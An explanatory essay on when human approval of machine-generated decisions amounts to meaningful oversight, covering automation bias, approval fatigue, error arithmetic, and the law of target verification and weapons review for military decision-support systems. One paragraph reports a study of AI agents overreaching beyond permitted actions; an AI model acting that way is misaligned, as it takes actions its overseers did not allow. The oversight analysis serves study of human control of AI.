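# When human approval of machine-generated decisions counts as meaningful oversight

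## What an approval is and what it is for

Human oversight of automated systems means that a person supervises a machine's decisions and can change them. Lawmakers and regulators ask for it where decisions have serious consequences. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Much of this oversight takes the form of an approval. Software proposes something, such as a target for a strike, the denial of an insurance claim or a command for a computer to run, and the proposal takes effect only once a person, the approver, consents. Software that recommends a decision and leaves the final choice to a person is called a decision-support system.

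In social media moderation, an automated system flags a video as potentially harmful, and a moderator, often employed by a subcontractor, has seconds to judge whether the flag is right. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, includes this work among its examples of people reviewing a machine's output under poor conditions. One moderator may accept the flag after studying the video, and another because the queue is long. The record of the decision looks the same in both cases, but only the first moderator was in a position to notice a mistake.

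### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several roles a person can have in an automated process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts them by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process requires the person's approval, the machine's decision does not take effect. If the person only monitors the process and can stop it, the decision does take effect. The two arrangements can look almost identical. On a scale of automation that human factors researchers published in 2000, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux treat the step between these levels as a change in kind, since an operator who looks away holds up the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

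A person can also set limits in advance on what the machine may do. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show how these forms combine. The car may need the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, which is approval. It may choose its own route around traffic but let the driver overrule it, which is monitoring. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so people can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

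Reviewers in each position also see the process differently. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an overall plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the steps that carry it out. Someone who reads the logs a week later may see every detail but can correct only future decisions.

The balance between these forms has shifted quickly for programmers who work with AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, used to ask by default for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue: people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In August 2026 the company announced a new default for most of its plans, under which an automated check lets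 safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the new mode caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual review did. Experienced users had already moved in this direction. Anthropic's usage measurements, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

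Rules that users write in advance are not a safe substitute for approval, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action in an initial randomized sample of 94 participants. The group with advance rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach by the agent than the group that approved actions one by one. The rules group had only 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

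### The act and its effect

Approval is an act, such as a click or a signature, that an organisation can easily count, whereas oversight is an effect on outcomes. Oversight is meaningful when a person's involvement reliably changes the outcome if the machine's proposal is wrong. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the quality of decisions and is not just a formality.

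Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is part of the process but does not oversee it. They also separate the two roles in principle, with the approver working inside the decision process and the overseer correcting it from outside, and they say that one person who holds both roles faces a conflict between them. The warning is sound, because people whose job is to keep a process moving have less critical distance from it. But an approver who regularly stops wrong proposals does change outcomes, and it would be odd to deny that this is oversight only because the approver is part of the process.

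One common reason an approval fails to serve its purpose is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites an older description of people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias becomes more likely as machines become more reliable, because it is rational to focus on other things when a system is nearly always right. A long run without bad consequences can also lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Experiments have found automation bias even in experienced radiologists. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that if reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

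Approval fatigue sets in as requests accumulate, and it can affect people who do not trust the machine at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it to the double role of users, who pursue their own goal with an AI agent while they are supposed to supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks the roles that users can take, lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for the approver's role. Extreme cases are easy to recognise. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process.

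### The purposes of an approver

Rules that require a human approver seldom state what that person should achieve. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind, including correcting the machine, slowing it down and preserving a human job. Four purposes are most relevant to approvals.

The most obvious purpose of an approval is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, but the comparison suggests that review helped and still left many errors in place.

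An approver may also apply judgment that the machine lacks. For example, software may estimate the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if the patient needs one. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but a physician who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions can see that the estimate does not apply.

An approver can also carry responsibility, so that someone answers for the result. Crootof and colleagues consider this legitimate if the approver has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. An approver who lacks these is what other researchers have called a "liability sponge" or "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure and so shields the system and the people who built or bought it.

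The last purpose of an approval is to show respect to the person the decision affects. Some hold that a human decision is more humane in itself. Others make the more modest argument that a human helps by doing specific things, such as taking account of individual circumstances or giving people a chance to contest the result. How much this purpose matters depends on the setting. It gives no reason to require human approval before a defence system shoots down an incoming missile, but it may entitle a defendant awaiting sentence to a human decision, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately than the judge.

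These purposes require different powers, so a process can serve one and fail another. An approver who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain decisions needs insight into the machine's reasons but doesn't need the power to change the decisions. One who is there to take the blame needs only to be present. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can say only that the computer will not allow anything else. The clerk gives the public a human being to deal with but cannot correct errors. Conversely, a benefits office could employ reviewers who catch most false accusations from the files alone and never hear from the accused.

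Catching errors and applying judgment are the core of meaningful oversight because, of an approval's purposes, they depend most directly on changing the outcome. Responsibility depends on them in turn, because it is hard to blame someone fairly for a result they could not have changed.

### Four conditions for an effective approver

Drawing on computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, Sterz and colleagues start from the claim that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk. They then identify four conditions a person must meet to do this.

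Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button does not work or the workplace disregards their objections by default. Epistemic access means that the person knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Self-control means that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, can take away this ability. Fitting intentions mean that the person actually wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved. Oversight is ineffective if a reviewer of university applications deliberately overrides the system to keep out applicants of a certain race, even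 if the reviewer has all the power and knowledge required.

In this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective approver is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much a given setting requires. The conditions therefore apply widely, but an organisation cannot tell from the definitions alone whether its approvers are effective enough.

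The conditions describe the person reviewing, but an organisation can mainly supply time, information and authority. Authority gives the reviewer causal power, and information gives them epistemic access. Time affects more than one condition, because a reviewer with a few seconds to respond may not learn enough to decide, and one with only a split second to override also loses causal power. A large volume of work also weakens self-control by exhausting the reviewer.

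Instructions from managers shape a reviewer's intentions. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but management told them to put volume before accuracy, and many processed notices without proper review. In Poland, advisers at job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Better information alone would have done little to improve oversight in either case.

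The EDPS adopts the four conditions but restates self-control as "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. This version is easier to write into a procedure, but it leaves out attention. A tired or bored approver can have every formal right to refuse and still fail to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) keeps attention as part of self-control, and adds that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can encourage good ones by making the work motivating.

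### How many wrong proposals get through

Three quantities are enough to describe how well an approver catches errors. The first is the error share, p, which is the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong proposals that the approver refuses. The false refusal rate, f, is the share of correct proposals that the approver refuses. Wrong proposals then pass at a rate of p(1 − d) and correct ones at a rate of (1 − p)(1 − f). The residual error rate, which is the share of approved proposals that are wrong, follows from the two:

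residual error rate = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that a machine makes 1,000 proposals and that 10% of them are wrong. The table compares two approvers. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Approver who accepts almost everything | Approver who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (d) | 5% | 80% |
| False refusal rate (f) | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 95 | 20 |
| Correct proposals approved | 900 | 810 |
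| Correct proposals refused | 0 | 90 |
| Residual error rate | about 9.5% | about 2.4% |

The first approver gave 995 approvals and left the error share almost the same as it would have been with no approver. The second cut it by about three quarters but refused more correct proposals (90) than wrong ones (80), because the machine makes nine times as many correct ones.

The formula must include false refusals because an approver who refused everything would have a detection rate of 100% but would be useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how well people check AI-assisted work: people can score well through suspicion alone if only the errors they catch are counted. Refusals lower the residual error rate only if the approver refuses wrong proposals at a higher rate than correct ones. If the two rates are equal, so that d equals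 f, the residual error rate is exactly p.

If the Michigan reviewers had received accusations of which 93% were wrong, and had refused none of the correct ones, they would have needed to refuse about 94% of the wrong ones to bring the error rate among the accusations they approved down to 44%. The real mix of cases was probably different, but the calculation shows that even when reviewers catch nearly all of a very inaccurate system's errors, many of the decisions they approve can still be wrong.

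The number of people harmed by errors depends on the volume of items reviewed as well as the residual error rate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, counts undetected errors as Vp(1 − d), where V is the volume of items for review. The approver who checks lets 20 wrong proposals through in every 1,000, and would let 200 through in 10,000 even if the detection rate held steady. Naito expects the detection rate to fall once the volume exceeds what reviewers have time for.

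An approver's detection rate can also change with the machine's settings. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people who checked the matches of commercial face recognition software. Human review significantly reduced false matches under a range of settings. But at the strictest setting, which allows about one false match in 100,000 comparisons of different people, the reviewers' detection rate was less than half the rate at looser settings, presumably because the remaining false matches are the most convincing. A drop of that size can cancel the benefit of a better machine. If the error share in the example fell from 10% to 5% and the detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, the residual error rate would rise from 2.4% to about 3.4%.

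## The legal duty to verify a target before an attack

In war, approving a wrong proposal can kill civilians, and no later correction can undo that. The law of armed conflict therefore requires an attacker to verify a target before attacking it. The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule applies equally when a decision-support system proposes the target, although its drafters wrote it for human planners and pilots.

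### What each clause requires

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects during military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that the duty covers troop movements and other manoeuvres as well as attacks. The clauses that follow set more specific duties for attacks.

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. During the negotiations, Switzerland objected that the wording could burden junior officers with decisions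 that belonged to their superiors. Jensen (2020) writes in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that most delegations wanted a single rule that also covered close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. Several people can therefore owe the duty at once. Quéguiner holds intelligence services responsible for unreliable information and commanders responsible for negligent decisions based on reliable information.

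The same people must choose weapons and tactics that avoid incidental harm to civilians, or at least minimise it. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges along their length, so that bombs that missed would fall in the river and not on houses. Planners must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

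The duty to verify a target continues after an attack is approved. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Quéguiner reads this as a personal duty of every member of the armed forces. An aircrew that sees a red cross on a supposed command centre must suspend the attack, report what it saw and ask for confirmation.

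On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia before anyone questioned whether it was military. Planners then began to doubt that it was, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack when they learned that there were civilian vehicles among the military ones.

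### Doubt about a target

Protocol I also sets presumptions for cases where an attacker's checks leave doubt about a target. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Quéguiner concludes that a commander in doubt must obtain more information before attacking, and that bombing on mere suspicion violates the law. The commander must be convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military, but does not need absolute certainty.

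Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. Decision-support systems make this gap harder to ignore because they can give their results as probabilities, and someone has to choose which probability is high enough. Suppose a score of 90 means a 90% chance that a person is a fighter. A commander who approves everyone with that score has decided that one error in ten is compatible with the presumption. Lawyers may disagree about whether it is.

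### Who is bound

States that have ratified Protocol I owe these duties under the treaty, which applies to international armed conflicts. The United States and Israel have not ratified it. France had not ratified it when a committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the international tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. France joined the year after the committee reported.

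Customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states, binds countries whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Jensen counts the precautions in attack among the rules that bind all states. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, says more cautiously that the duty to verify is "likely" part of custom. Custom also extends the duty to wars between a state and an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise describes customary rules on the conduct of hostilities that parallel Protocol I and apply to both international and internal conflicts.

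### What "feasible" means

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The second half of this definition was controversial. When the United Kingdom signed Protocol I, it declared that the relevant circumstances included those bearing on the success of military operations. Quéguiner notes that this seemed to let armies put their own interests first. The United Kingdom added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the treaty, and Belgium, Italy and Spain adopted the same reading, as did the states that revised the protocol on landmines in 1996.

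Wolf turns this definition into a test. Verification makes mistaken attacks on civilians less likely, but it can slow operations, use up staff, expose troops to danger or let real targets escape. Most rules of war do not allow a state to use such drawbacks as an excuse. For instance, a state cannot deliberately bomb civilians on the ground that sparing them is expensive. Wolf argues that a duty to do what is "feasible" is different, because the accepted meaning of that word includes military considerations. Under Wolf's test, a precaution is required when the number of civilians it would save outweighs its military disadvantages.

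On this view, the same precaution can be compulsory for one system and optional for another. Wolf imagines a measure that halves the share of proposed targets that are wrong. In a system where two in ten proposals are wrong, it would prevent 100 errors in every 1,000 proposals. In a system where one in 100 is wrong, it would prevent five, so the same delay might be justified in the first system but not in the second.

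Under Quéguiner's stricter reading, attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to get the most reliable information possible. A state need not buy the most precise weapons on the market, but it must use those it already has whenever practically possible. For example, a five-minute check against a second source might reveal an error once in 1,000 cases. If the target is a building that will still be there in five minutes, Quéguiner's standard requires the check. Under Wolf's standard, someone must first judge how much a five-minute delay matters before the check can be required.

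Wolf's test better explains why a less accurate system needs more checking. Its weakness is that lives and delay have no common unit and the party weighing them bears the delay, so an army that values speed highly enough could excuse almost any omission. Wolf does limit this by letting a state use the burden of a precaution to justify omitting it only if the attack would still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. Wolf also says that this weighing does not have to follow the proportionality rule for civilian harm.

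The presumption of civilian status further limits the plea that a check was too burdensome. The burden may explain why nobody made the check, but if the remaining evidence leaves the target's status in doubt, the target still counts as civilian.

An honest mistake is not necessarily a violation. The ICTY committee called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". Quéguiner distinguishes negligence, for which a state is responsible, from an error that occurs even though the attacker took all feasible precautions.

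### Five places where verification can fail

An approver usually sees a proposal near the end of a long process. Wolf divides that process into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. The examples of errors in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Lawyers and commanders decide which people or objects are lawful targets | They include a group's civilian office staff |
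| Choice of method | Commanders decide whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort targets from civilians | They choose a fast method that makes more mistakes than a slower one |
| Choice of features | Designers decide which signs mark a target | They pick signs that many civilians share |
| Classification | Software applies the signs and a person confirms or rejects the result | The software records a sign that the person does not show |
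| Identification and location | Analysts or software find the chosen person or building | They find the wrong one |

Traditional targeting typically required either classifying a person as an enemy or identifying who the person was. A soldier who met an armed stranger had to decide whether the stranger belonged to the enemy, but did not need a name. Using software to compile a list of people to be found later requires both steps. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right in 81% of cases.

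To show why the duty must cover identification, Wolf imagines a factory that lawyers have carefully and correctly judged to be a military objective. To protect the pilots, commanders order an attack from so high that the crew cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones nearby. Careless identification would make the lawyers' care useless. The ICTY committee similarly expected a commander both to set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and to use available technical means to identify targets during operations.

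Identifying people by their devices carries a similar risk. In the 2003 Iraq war, US forces used intercepted satellite phone signals to locate senior Iraqi leaders. Quéguiner notes that tracing a phone does not necessarily locate its owner, who may have changed phones before the attack.

### Errors that the final approver cannot see

Software may be able to detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Otherwise it has to rely on what Wolf calls proxy features, signs that tend to accompany that fact. A uniform is one example, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform only indicates that membership. It is a reliable sign when armies enforce its use, but members of many armed groups don't wear one. A system may then combine many weaker signs. Wolf illustrates this with disputed press reports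 that Israel's Lavender system used signs such as frequent changes of phone or address.

In one of Wolf's examples, a person who shows all of ten weak signs has a 90% chance of being a target. For people who show nine, the chance falls to 75–80%, depending on which sign is missing. If 1,000 people show all ten, on average 100 of them are not targets, even though the data about them are accurate and the software has worked as designed. An approver who compares each file with the list of signs will find a perfect match every time and approve all 1,000, so the detection rate is zero and the residual error rate is still 10%.

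The approver can catch some other mistakes this way, such as a change of address that never happened. But when the proxies themselves cause a false positive, the error lies in the link between the signs and the person's status, and the approver can find it only with evidence that the software has not used. Hospital staff records, for example, might show that a flagged person moves around because they are a doctor.

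Wolf distinguishes this kind of additional check from a "human plausibility test", in which the operator looks at the proposal and some of the data and judges whether the proposal seems right. An operator probably could not retrace the whole classification, particularly in the time that military operations usually allow. A plausibility test may expose a glaring mistake, but it gives the operator little independent reason to doubt a typical false positive. However, additional evidence takes time to examine and leads operators to reject some real targets.

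Much of the error rate is therefore set before the approver sees anything. Wolf describes a system in which 99% of the people who show every sign are targets, but only half of all targets show every sign. If there are 1,000 real targets, requiring a full match finds 500 of them and wrongly flags about five civilians. Commanders who want to find more targets can accept a partial match. If the looser rule found 800 targets and was right 90% of the time, it would also flag about 89 civilians. The approver receives a longer list but may not know that the rule has changed.

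The first precaution Wolf suggests when choosing features to identify targets is to establish how often they produce false positives. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the benefit of better features or an extra human check. The rate is also needed to judge whether the system is fit for use at all, since an extremely high rate could make the attacks indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if operators do not correct the errors.

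### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how an early error can survive human approval, although it involved no AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft struck the embassy and killed three people. The intended target was the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav government agency about 300 yards away. Zakaria (1999) reported for Reuters that it was the only target the CIA nominated in the 11-week campaign. An intelligence officer had worked out the agency's position using land navigation techniques unsuitable for aerial targeting.

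Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, blamed a series of errors. The CIA, which Tenet directed, had no procedural guidelines for its officers involved in targeting. Tenet said that gaps in the databases and procedural mistakes then kept later checks from revealing that the position given for the directorate was wrong or where the embassy really was. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Transcript* of a briefing three days after the strike, the main map in use dated from 1997. It showed the embassy at its old address and an unidentified building at the site the aircraft hit.

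Hess (2000) reported in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* that Tenet had warned about the state of intelligence databases two months before the Belgrade bombing. All of this is the American account. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* noted that Beijing did not accept the apology that came with it.

Wolf classifies the strike as a failure to identify the target correctly. Nobody had decided that an embassy was a lawful target, and the judgment that the directorate was one may have been sound. More approvers would not have helped if they had all consulted the same map. Someone who had visited the embassy could have stopped the attack, because they had information from outside the process.

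The case also shows how hard it is to judge a process by its record. The ICTY committee wrote that precautions are not necessarily inadequate if they fail in a small number of cases but work in a very high percentage. The misidentified building was a small share of the targets in NATO's whole campaign, but it was the only target the CIA had nominated. Quéguiner accepts the committee's point but insists that investigators must still examine the individual incident, and that attackers must adjust their precautions after failures.

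### Must a person review each target?

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to perform it. Under the text, planners must verify targets, but it does not say that a person must inspect each one. Military practice supports this reading. Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot attacks in bad weather without a clear view of the target. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis. Attacks like this are common, and artillery crews work in much the same way. If the law already accepts verification by a process spread over many people and machines, there is no obvious reason to reject a process in which software does more of the work, as long as the software does it well enough.

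The ICRC takes the opposite view. In a statement that Jensen quotes, it says that the rules require context-specific judgments from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that AI systems must allow them to make these judgments. The argument for this view is that the presumption of civilian status applies to each person individually, and a low average error rate does not show whether a particular person is a civilian. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, doubts that programmers can write code to assess this. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example, and deciding whether they do requires judging their actions and intentions. Andersin concludes that users must make their own legal assessment of a person's status, with enough staff and time to check what the software recommends.

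The pilot in Jensen's example could rely on others because a targeting cell, including a lawyer, had already reviewed that specific target. The example shows that the last person in the chain need not repeat the check, but it doesn't show that everyone can omit it, as Jensen's argument requires. The ICRC's argument is also incomplete. People already exercise judgment when they choose the features and the threshold, and the ICRC doesn't show why they must do so again for every name on the list.

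How much individual review the law requires therefore depends on what the earlier stages leave unresolved. A good process may settle nearly every case in advance if the signs are as reliable as an enforced uniform. If they are weak proxies, many cases remain in doubt, and someone may have to examine each one with new evidence. A party can justify inaccurate software by pointing to the person who approves its proposals only if that person catches enough of the errors. Wolf likewise considers both the software's false positives and the operator's rate of detecting them when asking whether a method of attack distinguishes well enough between targets and civilians.

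### Can an attacker plead a lack of time that it created?

A party that approves hundreds of targets a day may say that it had no time to check each one more closely. This argument has serious legal support. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the pace of the campaign. Wolf lists slower operations and fewer reviewed targets among the military disadvantages that a state may consider. Protocol I does not limit the number of attacks or require a minimum number of reviewers. Quéguiner also accepts that when targets appear suddenly, an attacker can do only an accelerated analysis based on criteria set in advance, though even this must leave room for practical precautions.

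Replying to Elliott in *Expedient or Reckless?*, Cox, a former military lawyer, draws on experience to defend the plea. Cox took part in thousands of legal reviews of targets and says that concerns raised in them prevented civilian casualties several times. But Cox regards legal review of every file as a best practice that is not always possible, especially in large-scale combat.

One argument against the plea that further verification was not feasible is that the duty covers those who "plan or decide" on an attack. Planning includes choosing how many targets to attack each day, and at that stage the planners can still add reviewers or lower the number. An assessment of what was feasible should therefore also consider what they could have done then. Otherwise, a party could reduce the care it owes to each civilian just by attacking more targets.

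Elliott applies a similar argument to the start of Israel's air campaign in Gaza in October 2023. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would allow about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target if the lawyers did nothing else. Elliott finds it implausible that they could review targets diligently that quickly. Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza at first, so the main threat to its forces came from rockets, and Elliott doubts that all the targets were active launch sites. The number of lawyers is a guess, and Israel had probably validated some of the targets before the war. The figures do not prove that the review failed, but they suggest that much of the haste was Israel's choice.

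In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey extend the argument to the 2026 US strikes on Iran, which hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. They warn that this pace can overwhelm the ability to verify targets. They also argue that technology can raise the legal standard by making additional precautions feasible. If software saves analysts several hours on each target, for instance, a commander could choose to have them spend some of that time on verification instead of using all of it to produce more targets.

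The source of the urgency matters a great deal. A rocket launcher that is about to fire may leave only minutes to decide, and better planning might not have provided more. A fixed building will usually still be there tomorrow, so even Wolf's balance will often favour the check. Delaying strikes on every fixed target would slow the whole campaign, which is a real disadvantage, but an attacker who makes this argument has to show that the speed was worth the additional mistaken strikes. After the embassy bombing, Tenet refused to use stretched resources or time pressure as an excuse, although this was a political admission and not a legal ruling.

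The text of Article 57 does not settle whether an attacker can plead lack of time, but the presumption of civilian status limits that plea. Lack of time, whoever caused it, may justify a shorter check. If that check leaves real doubt about whether the target is civilian, the attacker must find more time or call off the strike.

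## Weapons review and official standards of human judgment

Article 57 governs each attack, but by the time an attack is planned, the armed forces have bought the software, chosen its settings and decided how many people will check its output. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies while those choices are still open. It requires a weapons review, which is a legal examination of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before anyone uses it.

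### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A state that buys a finished system must also review it and cannot simply rely on the seller's government. Because the duty covers study and development, lawyers should be involved before engineers settle the design.

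Reviewers check the weapon against Protocol I and every other rule that binds the state. Some treaties ban particular weapons outright, such as chemical weapons. General rules forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, such as the V-2 rockets Germany launched at cities in the Second World War. The review covers normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot civilians with it.

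The review of a decision-support system depends heavily on what counts as normal use, which includes a person reading the system's proposals. How well that person can check them depends on staffing and pace. If the lawyers assume a careful analyst with an hour for each file, they may approve an arrangement that the army never puts into practice.

Outsiders can rarely find out what reviewers assumed. Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure or require publication, no international body checks the results, and very few states release them. States often have legitimate reasons to keep a weapon's performance secret, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether anyone examined the operator's role.

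The United States has not ratified the Protocol but orders legal reviews under its own rules. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a legal review whenever the military plans to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

### Does software that fires nothing need a review?

Protocol I does not define "means" or "method" of warfare. Lawyers usually take means to be weapons and the equipment that goes with them, and methods to be the ways armed forces fight.

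One view is that decision-support systems fall outside both terms because they only supply information. Maps and binoculars also help soldiers choose targets, and armies do not legally review each one. The map that misled American planners in the Belgrade bombing was outdated, but this did not make it an unlawful weapon. A person still decides whether to attack, and Article 57 already regulates that decision. Reviewing every program connected to targeting would also leave lawyers less time to review weapons.

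This reasoning is persuasive for a map but much less so for software that compiles the list of targets. An army that has software nominate hundreds of people a day, and has staff approve them one by one, has adopted a method of warfare. Article 36 covers means and methods as well as weapons, and those words would add little if the duty applied only to things that fire. The ICRC's guidance on weapons reviews supports the broader reading, since it includes the doctrine and operating procedures for using a weapon in the review.

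A sensible rule would require a weapons review when a system's normal output determines who or what the armed forces attack. Software that flags people as fighters from their phone records would need a review, but a weather forecast would not. A database of targets chosen by analysts is a borderline case, but it would need a review once it began to rank the targets or add new ones.

If the duty to review covered only weapons, a state could avoid it by separating the software from the weapon. The same program would need a review inside a drone but not on a server that sends the drone its coordinates, although civilians would face the same errors. Such arrangements may become more common. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) suggests that autonomy may eventually be found mainly in networks of connected platforms rather than in any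 single weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons probably leaves out software that only proposes targets, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, do not need this approval.

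A missile fired at someone on a machine-made list therefore counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from senior review, if an operator selected that person. This holds even if the operator only glanced at the file and checked nothing. Lawyers must still review the missile, but in this situation any mistake is more likely to be in the list.

### Testing the operator and the software together

A test of the software alone measures what share of its proposals are wrong, but not how many wrong targets the armed forces would attack, because that also depends on the people who approve the proposals and how fast they have to work.

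Suppose operators in an unhurried trial match the approver who checks in the earlier example, with a residual error rate of about 2.4%. If their detection rate falls from 80% to 40% at wartime pace and nothing else changes, they approve 60 wrong targets in every 1,000 proposals instead of 20, and the residual error rate rises to about 6.9%. These illustrative figures show how the same software could pass an unhurried trial and fail one run at wartime pace.

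A useful trial would therefore give operators as many cases as they would face in war, over shifts of realistic length, and include proposals the testers know are wrong. Such a trial could be large. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 paper from a British defence think tank, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. If each target took ten minutes to check, the checks would require 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. Testers would learn little about how such an operation performs from a trial in which a few analysts study a few dozen files.

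U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 meets part of this need for the weapons it covers. It requires tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and the military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. But it does not set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per operator.

Reviewers need to examine the procedure as closely as the code, because a change in procedure can remove the human approver. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. If the armed forces dropped that rule, the drone could attack without approval, without any change to its hardware.

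### When an update calls for a new review

Article 36 was written for weapons that stay much the same for years, but software can change every week. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved.

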